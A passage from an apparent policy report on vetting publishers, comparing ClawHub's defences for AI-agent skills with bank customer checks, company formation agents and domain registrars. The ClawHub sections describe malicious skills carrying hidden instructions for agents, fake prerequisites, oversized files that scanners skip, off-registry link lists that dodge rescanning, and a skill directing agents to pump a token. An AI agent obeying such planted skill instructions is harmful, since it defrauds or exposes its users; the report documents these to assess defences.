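ClawHub had a button for user reports by 5 February, when Intelligibberish's *341 Malicious Skills Found on ClawHub* (2026) mocked it as the platform's whole response. More than three reports from different users would hide a skill until a moderator looked at it. This could hide malware quickly, but four accounts could also hide a competitor's skill, so ClawHub threatened to ban people who abused the system. Reporting also relies on users paying attention, and *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that 78% of the skills listed in June had neither a star nor a comment.

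OpenClaw then began scanning for malware, on 7 February according to Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*. It sent each newly published skill to VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus engines and uses a language model to summarise what the skill does. ClawHub blocked downloads of skills judged malicious, put a warning on suspicious ones and approved the rest automatically. It rescanned every active skill daily. In announcing the scans, OpenClaw conceded that they would produce some false positives and could miss harmful instructions written in ordinary language.

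OpenClaw probably began automatically banning malware publishers in February or soon after, since it wrote in June that its work with VirusTotal had made these bans possible. Under its current usage rules, OpenClaw can ban repeat or severe offenders, and it doesn't promise a warning in obvious cases. A ban applies to an account, so its owner can return with any other GitHub account that is old enough.

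On 1 June OpenClaw announced a partnership with NVIDIA and described how it reviews skills before publication. Three scanners examine each new version. One looks for dangerous patterns in the code, VirusTotal looks for malware, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector looks for hidden instructions and for differences between a skill's stated purpose and what it does. A language model, ClawScan, then labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious based on their findings and the skill's origin and moderation history. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, though OpenClaw had assumed that the scanners would mostly agree.

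Under the rules in OpenClaw's *Publishing*, ClawHub keeps a new release hidden until the checks pass. If the checks find malicious content, keep failing or time out, ClawHub doesn't publish the release. This closes the gap in the February system, which scanned skills after publishing them.

Later in June ClawHub had to deal with impersonation by publishers. Manifold Security found that strangers had used OpenClaw's or ClawHub's own name to publish 23 of 1,508 listings. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) calls this practice scope squatting. The figures come from *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, a machine-written DoNews brief, which also reports no evidence of malicious code, so a malware scanner would have had nothing to find. ClawHub tightened its naming rules on 17 June and had removed the listings by 19 June.

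A plugin whose name starts with an organisation's handle must now come from an account with access to that handle. Someone who finds their brand already taken can claim it by submitting public proof, which staff review. This is the closest ClawHub comes to verifying identity, and it covers only disputed or reserved names. Publishers also can't tag their own skills as "verified", "official" or "trusted".

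Publishers have some recourse when the checks are wrong. They can request a new scan under OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation*, and banned users can appeal through a form under ClawHub's *Moderation and Account Safety*, whereas appeals to the MCP Registry are handled publicly on GitHub. If the scanners block a skill, its publisher can also download the results, fix the problem and submit a new version.

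### What later audits found

Unit 42 studied ClawHub from February to May, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were the main defences, and found five malicious skills that were still available. Two used the same kind of fake prerequisite as the ClawHavoc skills, more than three months after Koi had described it. A third was so large that scanners were liable to skip it. The last two were financial schemes. One answered questions about banks and brokers with links that earned its publisher a commission, and the other had agents pool cryptocurrency to inflate a token that its operator had bought cheaply.

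After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. The researchers wrote up only the skills they found, so it is unclear how many others remained. The commission scheme also shows a limit of rescanning, because the publisher kept the list of links on an outside website and could change it without changing the skill.

The clean-up of known malware looks better. When Zhao and colleagues checked again on 15 July, they could find only 23 of their 627 malicious skills in the registry's records. ClawHub had labelled 19 of these malicious and the other four suspicious. The check didn't cover skills published after April.

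Xiong and Zhang compared the scanners with human judgement. Two annotators examined 180 skills without seeing the scan results and decided which needed human review. The three scanners flagged between 22% and 61% of those, and wrongly flagged between 5% and 19% of the others. These figures are a rough guide at best, because a skill could need review without being malicious, and the sample came from a pool of just 276 skills that hadn't changed since March.

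Other registries have had malware too. In November the security company AIR found a malicious skill on skills.sh that had passed three separate audits, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). The attacker's original account was gone, but 487 public code repositories still carried the malware. Twenty of them belonged to real developers and had been compromised with a stolen access token, so checking the identities of their owners would not have exposed the attacker.

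### Checking publishers or checking content

No available data separate the effect of checking publishers from the effect of checking content. Reports and scanning arrived within days of each other, when the account-age rule was already in force. Scan results trigger the bans, and ClawScan uses moderation history when it assesses a new skill. ClawHub has never required the kind of identity check that Google is introducing for Android developers, so the effect of identity verification can't be measured there.

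The malware was concentrated in a few accounts, which suggests that acting against publishers is efficient. Removing two accounts would have taken down 88% of the skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed as malicious. But somebody would first have had to identify at least one malicious skill from each account by looking at its content. Banning the accounts would then have saved the work of finding the rest one at a time.

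ClawHub could probably learn more from its own records. If it did raise the minimum account age from 7 days to 14, it could compare malicious uploads before and after the change. A fall in the total would suggest that the longer wait deterred some attackers. If the total stayed the same but the malware came from slightly older accounts, the attackers had waited. The June release notes mention stored account ages, so the data may exist. OpenClaw has released a dataset, but it is designed for comparing scanners.

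### How many honest publishers a check turns away

Any check that refuses publishers will turn away some honest ones. How many depends on its accuracy and on how rare malicious publishers are. Let *p* be the share of publishers who are malicious, *d* the share of those that the check detects, and *f* the share of honest publishers that it flags by mistake. If the operator refuses everyone the check flags, then:

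honest publishers refused per malicious one stopped = (1 − *p*) × *f* ÷ (*p* × *d*)

If we assume for now that each publisher submits one skill, the figures from Koi's first audit give 341 malicious publishers out of 2,857. A check that detects 90% of malicious publishers and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones would stop 307 of the 341 and refuse 126 of the 2,516 honest publishers. It would refuse about two honest publishers for every five malicious ones it stopped, a ratio many operators would accept during an attack.

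Now suppose that the check is as accurate as before, but only 1 publisher in 1,000 is malicious. Out of 100,000 publishers, the check stops 90 of the 100 malicious ones. It also refuses 4,995 of the 99,900 honest ones, or 55.5 for each malicious publisher stopped.

| Check | Detects | Wrongly flags | Honest refused per malicious stopped, at 11.9% | At 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 90% | 5% | 0.4 | 55.5 |
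| Assumed, fewer false alarms | 90% | 1% | 0.1 | 11.1 |
| Language-model scanner, rates from Xiong and Zhang | 61.06% | 18.72% | 2.3 | 306 |
| Code-pattern scanner, rates from Xiong and Zhang | 21.67% | 4.62% | 1.6 | 213 |

The last two rows are only illustrative because Xiong and Zhang measured how well the scanners spot skills that need review, a broader category than malware.

The lower share is probably more realistic, because Koi counted skills rather than publishers, and a few accounts published most of the malicious skills. If the honest publishers in its audit had averaged two skills each, the audit would have covered 1,258 of them. The twelve malicious accounts that Antiy CERT identified would then make up about 1% of publishers, and the first check in the table would refuse about six honest publishers for each malicious one. Bans lower the share further, so a check then refuses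 more honest publishers for each malicious one it catches. Without the two largest malicious publishers, the April data of Zhao and colleagues contain 75 malicious skills in 65,605, or about 1 in 875.

The same effect appears in their own scanner's results. On a test set in which half the skills were malicious, about 80% of its flags were correct on average. On ClawHub, reviewers confirmed only 25% of its flags. Some of the unconfirmed skills may have been malicious too, but a registry that refused all of them would have received many complaints.

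ClawHub avoids much of this problem by not refusing every skill it has doubts about. On 31 May it had labelled 25,504 skills suspicious and 206 malicious. If it had also refused the suspicious ones, it would have turned away about 124 of them for each skill labelled malicious. A registry could also have a person review each flag before it refuses anyone. In the 1-in-1,000 example, the check flags 5,085 publishers, so reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 850 hours.

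The formula also works for identity checks. The false alarms are honest people who lack an acceptable document, or who give up because they don't want to send one to a software registry. The attackers detected are those who can't or won't supply a usable identity, whether their own or a straw registrant's. ClawHub's experience gives no estimate of either rate. If 1 in 1,000 publishers were malicious, and the requirement lost 5% of honest publishers and stopped half of the malicious ones, it would turn away about 100 honest publishers for each malicious one it stopped. Someone without an acceptable document may also have no way to fix the problem, whereas a publisher whose skill the scanners wrongly flag can change it and try again.

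## Customer checks by banks and company formation agents

Identity checks have a much longer record in finance than in software. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, part of anti-money-laundering law, require banks to identify their customers. Many countries put the same duty on company formation agents, which set up companies for other people. These firms resemble agent registries more than banks do, because they create a legal identity that strangers will rely on and then see little of what its owner does with it. Researchers have tested formation agents by posing as customers.

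### What a bank has to do

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a body of governments, sets the international standards for customer checks in its Recommendations (FATF, 2012), which it last amended in June 2026. The Recommendations have no legal force of their own, so each country writes them into national law. In the United States, that law is mainly the Bank Secrecy Act. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) administers it.

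Suppose the fraudster in the invoice example forms a company with a name like the supplier's and opens a US bank account to receive the $50,000. The bank should take these steps:

1. Identify the customer. The bank collects the company's name, address and official number, and checks them against documents or independent records.
2. Find the beneficial owner, meaning the person who really owns or controls the company. GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, gives the test in US company-ownership law as at least 25% of the ownership or substantial control.
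3. Screen the company and the people behind it against sanctions lists.
4. Rate the risk from the customer's country, business and expected transactions, and ask more of the riskier ones. FATF calls this the risk-based approach.
5. Monitor the account. A new company that receives $50,000 from a stranger and tries to send it abroad the same afternoon should set off an alert.
6. Report. If staff can't explain the alert, they send FinCEN a suspicious activity report (SAR). They also report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, whether or not anything looks wrong.
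7. Keep the records, generally for at least five years.
8. Never tell the customer about a SAR.

The first four steps happen at sign-up, and a fraudster with a clean record and a genuine passport could pass them all. The next two depend on seeing the money move. The secrecy rule stops suspects from emptying their accounts, but it also makes appeals difficult, because a customer who loses an account may never learn why. ClawHub can show publishers their scan results, but a registry bound by a bank's secrecy rule couldn't show people its reports about them.

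Banks comply partly because the penalties for failing to do so are large. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists three civil penalties totaling over $1.3 billion, against TD Bank, the cash carrier Brink's and a casino. FinCEN can also cut a foreign firm off from the US financial system, as it did to Cambodia's Huione Group in October 2025.

### Asking for an untraceable company

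A shell company has no real business, but it can hold a bank account and own property. Most shell companies are legal and harmless. Criminals want ones that nobody can trace to their owners. FATF's standards require countries to ensure that the authorities can find out who owns any company.

The political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether formation agents follow this rule in *Global Shell Games*. They searched Google for providers in every country and found 3,773, of which 1,785 were American. In 2010 and 2011 they sent these firms 7,466 emails in the names of 21 invented consultants (a later paper by the team counts 7,146). Each consultant wanted to set up a company to limit liability, pay less tax and keep things confidential, and asked what it would cost and which identity documents the firm needed.

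They assigned the emails at random, as in a drug trial. The placebo came from a consultant in a rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. Other versions changed one feature of the approach:

- In the corruption email, the consultant came from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea, and advised on government procurement.
- In the terrorism email, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities.
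- Two emails told the firm about the FATF rule, and one of them also mentioned penalties. American firms got a version naming the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority.
- In the premium email, the consultant offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

Two people coded every reply separately. They counted a firm as compliant if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID, partly compliant if it accepted weaker identification, and non-compliant if it asked for no identification. The researchers bought no companies and destroyed the data that identified individual firms.

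Of the firms that replied, 22% asked for no identification. About a quarter wanted certified documents, another quarter would accept weaker documents, and the rest refused the business. One firm told a consultant with the terrorism profile that it could arrange anonymity "for an extra $25".

The results for the international sample, which included only 63 American firms, were:

| Email | Sent | No reply | Refused | Certified ID | Weaker ID | No ID | Certified ID, as share of replies |
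|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 1,118 | 44.9% | 11.1% | 18.9% | 16.5% | 8.7% | 34.3% |
| FATF rule | 391 | 48.6% | 9.2% | 16.9% | 16.4% | 9.0% | 32.8% |
| FATF rule and penalties | 383 | 49.6% | 7.6% | 15.9% | 19.3% | 7.6% | 31.6% |
| Premium | 381 | 49.9% | 12.3% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 6.0% | 28.3% |
| Corruption | 429 | 53.6% | 8.4% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 8.9% | 32.7% |
| Terrorism | 425 | 58.1% | 10.1% | 15.3% | 11.1% | 5.4% | 36.5% |

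Under the risk-based approach, the corruption and terrorism emails should have led to more requests for certified documents. Instead, more firms ignored them, and those that answered treated the sender much like anyone else. Findley and colleagues say in their summary that firms replying to the corruption email were less likely to demand certified documents. By their own counts, 32.7% did, against 34.3% for the placebo, so the fall in compliance across all emails came mostly from the extra silence. (Comparisons among replies are rough, because the email itself affects who replies.)

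The premium result is also weaker than the summary suggests. Firms that were offered extra money were less likely to ask for certified documents, a statistically significant difference, but they were no more likely to offer an anonymous company.

Firms that didn't reply could have been politely turning away a suspicious customer. To test this, the researchers sent a harmless question to the firms that had never answered, and about nine in ten ignored that too. Most of the silence therefore had nothing to do with risk, though some of it did, since the terrorism email went unanswered 13 percentage points more often than the placebo.

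### Where the checks worked

American firms did badly at checking identity. Of the US firms that replied, 41.5% asked for no identification, compared with 16.5% internationally. Only 10 of 1,722 asked for certified documents. Mentioning the IRS significantly reduced the share offering an anonymous company, from 11.1% to 7.6%, but didn't lead more firms to ask for certified documents.

The researchers express the results as a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer must approach to get an offer of an anonymous company. They calculate it by dividing one by the non-compliance rate. The count was 7.8 in developed countries, 12 in developing countries and 25.2 in tax havens. No firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered an anonymous company.

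Tax havens did better partly because richer countries had pressed them to tighten their rules. Several countries that regulate formation agents had near-perfect records, whereas the United States didn't license its agents. Expense can't explain the difference, since poorer countries did better than richer ones. So when somebody inspects the intermediaries, identity checks can work, at least in getting firms to ask for documents.

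The 22% figure is a low estimate of the share of firms a determined criminal could get past. The experiment didn't test whether firms that asked for a passport would notice a forged one, and a straw registrant could supply a real one.

The count also makes it possible to estimate displacement. If a share *q* of firms will sell an anonymous company and each decides independently, the chance of finding at least one among *n* firms is:

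1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

At the international rate of 8.4%, a criminal who emails twelve firms has a 65% chance of finding one that will sell an anonymous company, and emailing fifty raises the chance to almost 99%. At the tax havens' rate of about 4%, fifty emails still give an 87% chance. Halving the share of firms that will sell an anonymous company therefore does little to hinder a criminal who is willing to send fifty emails. ANS would have the same problem because any organisation could run a registration authority, and a criminal would need to find only one careless authority unless relying parties refused its certificates.

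### Ten years later

In 2020 and 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with a larger pool of firms. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) report in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* that 10% of approaches led to an offer that required no identification, up from 8.7%. The share of firms asking for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two pools differed and the changes are small, so it's safer to conclude that checks hadn't improved than that they had got worse.

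Governments had tightened the rules in the meantime. The paper also compares the first experiment's results with a database of national laws. It finds that stricter laws were associated with better behaviour but explained only about 17% of the variation between jurisdictions.

One popular reform in that decade was a public register of beneficial owners. In Britain, companies declared their own owners and didn't have to provide proof at the time, and one entry named a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Agent registries could collect similarly false entries if they add an optional field for a legal entity without checking it.

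Banks didn't do much better. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) formed real shell companies and emailed thousands of requests for accounts to banks around the world. Some of the companies looked like risks for corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked innocent. The banks barely distinguished between them, and offers of more money made little difference either. The researchers suggest that banks may follow a script no matter who is asking, which would explain both results. But an email exchange comes before most of a bank's checks, so some banks may have caught the risky companies later.

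### What the reports achieve

US banks and other firms sent FinCEN 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022. They also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions.

Nobody knows what share of the SARs proved useful. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) reported GAO's finding that law enforcement agencies largely don't record how they use the reports or whether they affect cases. The data on cash reports is better, and GAO found that agencies had used FinCEN's search portal to open only about 5.4% of those filed from 2014 through 2023.

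FinCEN gives some indirect evidence of how much suspicious activity reports (SARs) are used. Subjects of five FBI programmes appeared in about 20,100 of the year's SARs, or 0.4% of the total. This figure understates the use of SARs, since other agencies also read them and a report may matter years later. The FBI also counts 2,795 people convicted that year in cases linked to bank reports.

At the IRS's criminal investigation division, the main subject of 88.6% of new cases already appeared in a bank report, but only 11.7% of cases began with such a report, mostly a suspicious activity report (SAR). Bank reports therefore seem to help investigators build cases more than discover them. This suggests that a registry's accurate records could be useful to investigators even if its staff never spotted a crime themselves.

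FinCEN also cites a survey in which 91% of users found the data valuable, but warns that the response rate was low. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, accuses FinCEN of breaking the law by not publishing the full data needed to judge the system.

According to the IRS, teams that review suspicious activity reports (SARs) around the country seized $385.4 million over three years. Firms filed about 14.1 million SARs in that time, so the seizures came to about $27 per report. An hour of a trained employee's time probably costs more. But these seizures are only one possible benefit of SARs, and the figure leaves out any crime the reports deter. Nobody can reliably calculate the share of criminal money intercepted, because the total amount of criminal money is unknown.

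The best results came from a programme through which FinCEN asks its foreign counterparts to freeze the money when a victim reports a fraudulent transfer quickly enough. Victims reported $362.6 million in such transfers in 2025, of which the counterparts froze $182.2 million and returned $95.5 million. Half of the frozen money came from business email compromise, which includes fraud by false invoice. But the average referral was for about $925,000, so it's unclear how often the programme would act on a $50,000 invoice. A registry could help by quickly identifying the agent's owner, though only the banks can stop the money.

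### Why banks report too much

Filing an unnecessary SAR costs a bank little, but failing to file a necessary one may cost it a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a report costs $100 to prepare, that one odd-looking transaction in 1,000 is criminal, and that missing it would cost the bank $1 million in penalties. Not reporting then has an expected cost of $1,000 per transaction, so the bank should report all 1,000, even though 999 are innocent. Banks do face this incentive, and any law that punished registries only for failing to report would give registries the same one.

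If each SAR took two hours of staff time, the 2025 total would occupy almost 5,000 full-time employees. This estimate excludes the alerts that staff examine and dismiss, and all checks on new customers.

A large number of reports doesn't show that a bank is vigilant. Gao, Pacelli and Schneemeier (2022) used shale gas growth in unrelated states to study how banks' circumstances affect their reporting. Banks more exposed to that growth filed fewer suspicious activity reports, and banks that filed more were more likely to commit violations later. They conclude that lax banks and criminal customers tend to find each other. This looks like displacement among banks. A regulator who rewarded registries for the number of reports they filed might therefore reward the ones that attracted the most fraudsters.

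### Lawful customers and privacy

Risk ratings give banks a reason to drop customers who have done nothing wrong, a practice known as de-risking. If an account earns a bank $100 a year and its risk rating requires a $300 review, the bank loses money even if the customer is honest. The easiest solution is to close every account of that type. Charities that work in war zones and people who send money to poor countries are obvious candidates to lose their accounts.

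FinDev Gateway's *FATF Updates Guidance on Financial Inclusion and AML Measures* (2025) reports that FATF strengthened its first Recommendation that year to encourage proportionate checks and bring more people into formal finance.

*Global Shell Games* offers a rough measure of how this affects lawful customers, although that wasn't its purpose. An honest consultant from Uzbekistan who worked in procurement would have sent much the same email as the suspicious one. Emails with the corruption profile went unanswered 8.7 percentage points more often than the placebo emails, and the firms that did reply didn't check the sender any more closely. Honest people with that profile would have had fewer providers to choose from, and society would have gained little protection.

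A free registry would have an even stronger incentive to do this, since any review costs more than the registrant brings in. It might block all registrants from certain countries.

Bank reporting also raises privacy concerns. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Wyden, lawmakers ask GAO to investigate whether the FBI and FinCEN have directed banks to carry out "dragnet searches" of customers who had done nothing suspicious. According to Coin Center's *Congress wants answers on agency surveillance of Americans' bank accounts*, the agencies may have circulated broad characteristics and encouraged banks to file suspicious activity reports on customers who matched them. The lawmakers complain that no court reviews these directives and that the banks can't tell the customers about them. Coin Center campaigns for cryptocurrency users, and the allegations are unproven. Still, the authorities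 could ask a registry that collected passports for its own purposes to run searches it never planned.

### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

The United States has scaled back its collection of company ownership information. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, which opened a confidential database in January 2024. In March 2025, after several lawsuits, FinCEN exempted all American companies and owners. According to GAO, this cut the number of companies covered by about 99%, from 32.5 million to roughly 124,000. Searches by the six agencies with pilot access fell from 836 in September 2024 to 80 in March 2026, and three of the agencies left the pilot. As of June 2026, FinCEN hadn't made the exemption final.

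Since February 2026, banks no longer have to identify and verify a company's beneficial owners every time it opens a new account.

In April FinCEN proposed changing how regulators judge banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) describes a shift from following procedures to measurable effectiveness, while keeping the same basic structure. Regulators would concentrate on significant or systemic failures instead of minor technical ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Proposes New Rule AML/CFT Programs* (2026). Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* adds that banks would get credit for giving the authorities highly useful information and for using tools such as AI. The rule would take effect a year after it is final.

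This could reduce defensive reporting if banks believe regulators will forgive an honest miss. It would also give FinCEN a reason to find out which reports are useful, which it should know before anyone builds a similar system for software.

The European Union is centralising its rules instead. A regulation adopted in 2024 sets common customer-check rules for all member states, and most of it applies from July 2027. A new EU authority in Frankfurt is due to start directly supervising some of the riskiest cross-border financial firms in 2028.

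### What a registry lacks

| | Bank | Company formation agent | Agent registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it sees after sign-up | Payments through the account | Renewals, and perhaps the company's post | Changes to the entry, and complaints |
| Income from a customer | Fees and interest for years | Often a few hundred to a few thousand dollars per company | Often nothing |
| Who inspects its checks | A financial supervisor | A licensing authority in some countries | Generally nobody |
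| Legal protection for reporting | A shield against customers' claims, in US law | Depends on the country | No special protection |

Registry operators don't see payments, which matters most for monitoring and reporting. A bank can notice $50,000 entering and leaving an account, but a registry operator sees the same entry before and after a fraud. If the law required operators to report suspicious behaviour, they would have to judge it mainly from names, descriptions and complaints, and would probably report a great many innocent agents that resemble fraudulent ones.

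Revenue determines how thorough the checks can be. Formation agents charged several hundred dollars, which could cover the cost of examining a passport, yet many still didn't ask for one. The volunteers who run the MCP Registry collect no such fee. A registry could charge for verified entries and leave basic ones free, but fraudsters would then choose basic entries and rely on customers not noticing the difference.

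A law can add supervision, as a proposed US customer-identification rule would do for cloud firms. The experiment suggests that supervision matters more than the wording of the duty. Telling formation agents about the duty changed almost nothing, whereas places that licensed and inspected them could achieve nearly full compliance. Drake's plan to audit the registrars in AIRS would also add supervision, but it still needs an accreditation body.

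US law protects a bank if a customer sues over being reported in a suspicious activity report (SAR). Technology firms that report users to the police can't count on such broad protection, and neither could a registry that wrongly reported a competitor's agent. US law also lets financial firms share information about suspected money laundering with one another. More than 7,200 institutions have registered to do so, and about 65,500 SARs in 2025, or 1.4% of that year's total, mentioned such sharing. The authorities can also ask banks whether they hold accounts for named suspects. In 2025 they made 1,065 such requests, covering 6,883 people and organisations. Registries would need a similar arrangement to stop a registrant banned by one registry from moving to another, with safeguards for people put on a shared list of banned registrants by mistake.

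### Who the customer is when an agent pays

The customer is harder to identify when an agent pays another agent than when a person opens a bank account, because the customer could be the software, the company that runs it, or the person whose money it spends.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* holds that the person or firm behind an agent remains the legal customer and stays responsible, and that the agent is a tool acting for them. But a bank needs to check more than the account holder's name, because one account may serve several agents with different permissions, and one agent may work for several clients. The paper's "Know Your Agent" checks therefore cover the agent's identity, capability and authority, who can stop it, and the instruction, data and software that led to a given action (its provenance).

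It is easy to confuse what an agent can do with what it is allowed to do. An agent may be able to send $50,000 because someone connected it to the firm's account, even though its instructions allow it to pay only known suppliers. The paper suggests putting hard limits, such as spending caps and lists of approved payees, in the digital wallet that holds the money, so that they apply even if the agent misbehaves. More difficult judgements, such as whether a new supplier is suitable, would be made outside the wallet, and a person would settle doubtful cases.

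In the invoice example, a list of approved payees would block the look-alike unless someone had already added it. Provenance records would show where the payment agent got the false details, which could help decide who bears the loss. But these checks mostly concern the payer's own agent, and the payer would still depend on someone else to have identified the supplier's agent.

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe an autonomous financial agent as several things at once, including a user of a payment network and a financial intermediary bound by regulation. If that is right, an agent that moves money for other people may have customers of its own, and whoever runs it might have to check them. A developer who publishes a payment agent could take on a bank's duties without expecting to.

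Some payment systems have no accounts, so they avoid the question of whether to vet account holders. Under x402, a protocol begun by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, a website answers an agent's request with a price, and the agent pays from its wallet and repeats the request. The two sides need no existing billing relationship, so the seller may never learn who is paying. This is convenient for buying a single piece of data, which wouldn't justify a contract and an invoice. Mao and colleagues cite an unaudited figure of over $3 million in payments between agents on one platform, made without escrow or verification.

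A registry could in principle supply the missing identity. ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, provides registers of agents and of feedback about them. But *Agent-to-Agent Finance* cites research showing that many of the entries are placeholders with no working agent, and a bank couldn't treat such an entry as a customer. Under the A-corp proposal, the bank would at least be dealing with a company with identifiable owners. It would then have to find the beneficial owner of a shell company, and given formation agents' record, it probably shouldn't rely on whoever set up the company to have checked who owns it.

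## Domain registrars and abusive registrations

Domain registrars, like agent registries, give strangers names that other people will trust. Their record is easier to study than banks' because anyone can see which domain names exist, and security groups publish lists of the ones criminals use. Researchers can therefore count abusive domains before and after a rule changes.

### Who runs the domain system

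A bakery that wants a .com name might buy it from its web designer, who acts as a reseller for a registrar such as GoDaddy. The registrar keeps the contact details of the bakery (the registrant) and enters the name in a central database that belongs to Verisign, the registry operator for .com. Each ending, or top-level domain (TLD), has one registry operator in charge of it.

ICANN, a non-profit corporation, coordinates the domain name system. It accredits registrars to sell names under generic endings such as .com and .shop, and it has contracts with both the registrars and the registry operators that run those endings. It has no contracts that cover abuse handling with the operators of country endings such as Denmark's .dk. Those operators follow national law and their own policies, according to *INFERMAL* by Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025).

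### What the contract requires

A registrar has 15 days after a sale to check that the registrant's contact details are in a valid format and that the registrant responds to a message sent to the email address or phone number. If nobody responds, the registrar must suspend the domain name or verify the details by hand. These checks don't establish who the registrant is, since a disposable email address is enough to pass them.

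A phishing campaign can be over within hours, long before the fifteen-day deadline. Governments want ICANN to review the deadline, according to *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a briefing for the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), which represents them at ICANN.

Registrars must also publish an email address or web form for reports of abuse, and confirm receipt of each report. Before April 2024 they had to investigate reports and respond, but the contract didn't clearly require them to stop the abuse. Now a registrar must act promptly once it has actionable evidence that someone is using a domain name for one of five listed harms. Evidence is actionable if it supports a reasonable judgement. A screenshot of a fake login page with its full address is one example. Registry operators have a similar duty, which they can meet by passing the evidence to the registrar.

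ICANN's *Advisory* on the rules describes two cases. In the first, a new customer's five-day-old name shows only a copy of a bank's login page, and the registrar suspends the name within two business days. In the second, a phishing page appears at city.autobrand.tld. A car dealer registered autobrand.tld three years ago, and the subdomain seems to belong to one of its franchisees. Someone has probably broken into the site. Registrars can suspend only the whole of autobrand.tld, which would cut off the company's email and all the other franchisees, so the registrar tells the company to remove the page by a certain date.

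The five harms are phishing, malware, botnets (networks of infected computers), pharming (secretly redirecting people to a fraudulent site) and spam used to deliver any of the other four. NiceNIC, a registrar, lists complaints that may fall outside the definition, including copyright and trademark disputes, defamation and general allegations of fraud. CircleID points out that a narrow definition helps protect lawful speech. Suspending a domain over one objectionable page also takes down the rest of the site.

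The $50,000 invoice might not count as phishing. ICANN defines phishing as tricking a victim into revealing sensitive information, and the look-alike agent asks for money instead. The agent's registrar would still have to investigate a complaint and respond, but it could reasonably conclude that the new duty to stop the abuse didn't apply.

### Enforcement and new policy

ICANN's staff opened 463 investigations under the new rules between April 2024 and early December 2025 and issued four formal notices of breach, according to ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026). A fifth notice, in January, concerned a failure to investigate reports about nearly 20,000 domain names allegedly tied to investment and cryptocurrency fraud. So ICANN sometimes enforces the older duty to investigate where the five harms aren't at issue.

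NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement* counts nearly 530 investigations over two years, which contributed to action against more than 25,000 abusive names. That 25,000 is small compared with the 725,000 blocklisted names that criminals had registered, a count for the year to April 2023 cited by Nosyk and colleagues. But registrars remove many names without prompting from ICANN, and CADE's *ICANN updates data on DNS abuse enforcement* warns that more cases don't automatically mean stronger enforcement.

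ICANN (2026) reports that it closed 1,251 complaints about registrars in July 2026, of which 937 were out of scope. An agent registry with a public complaints form should also expect to spend staff time on complaints it can't deal with.

ICANN's most severe sanction is ending a registrar's accreditation. Its *Contractual Compliance Report* (2026) records termination notices to eleven registrars in April for failing to fix earlier breaches, which may have been unrelated to abuse. ICANN also plans to rely less on complaints. Under its *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026), it would select companies for review by their abuse indicators and then measure whether reported names are taken down faster.

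Under the present contract, if an attacker has 200 phishing names in one account and somebody reports one, the registrar has no duty to look at the other 199. In December 2025 the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), which makes ICANN's policy for generic endings, started work on a rule to close this gap. GNSO's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026), published in August, proposes that a registrar with actionable evidence against one name must check for associated names. It could look for a shared account, contact details, servers or naming pattern. A registrar that sells through resellers could let them do some of the checking but would remain responsible.

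To protect honest customers, the proposal says registrars should use no more personal data than they need and shouldn't assume that names belong together just because they share a reseller or a privacy service. It also doesn't apply when an attacker has hijacked an innocent registrant's site. Registrars don't have to check with each other under the proposal, so an attacker who spreads 200 names over ten registrars might lose only 20 at a time. CADE's *ICANN opens public comment on DNS abuse mitigation proposals* reports a 40-day consultation on the draft.

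A second policy process is due to follow, on the automated tools that let new customers register names in bulk. The GAC briefing also mentions a proposal to let registrants challenge mistaken suspensions. ICANN's policymakers didn't select it for immediate work, although it would matter more as registrars start suspending names by association.

### Article 28 of NIS2

The European Union has put some of these duties into law. Article 28 of its NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law adopted in 2022, covers registry operators and everyone who provides registration services, including resellers and privacy services. They must keep an accurate database with each registrant's name, email address and phone number. They must also have, and publish, procedures for verifying this data. They have to publish registration data that isn't personal and answer justified requests for the rest within 72 hours.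 Registry operators and registrars are supposed to cooperate to avoid collecting the same data twice.

Nosyk and colleagues read the directive as requiring verification of at least one means of contact, which is close to what ICANN already asks for. The directive does not require passport checks. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law. Many missed the deadline, and Germany's law took effect only in December 2025.

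Denmark goes further than the minimum. According to OpenSRS, a wholesale service for domain resellers, some .dk registrants under NIS2 get their name immediately, some must confirm an email address, and others must pass a full check of their data and identity. Companies must also give a public email address that contains no personal data.

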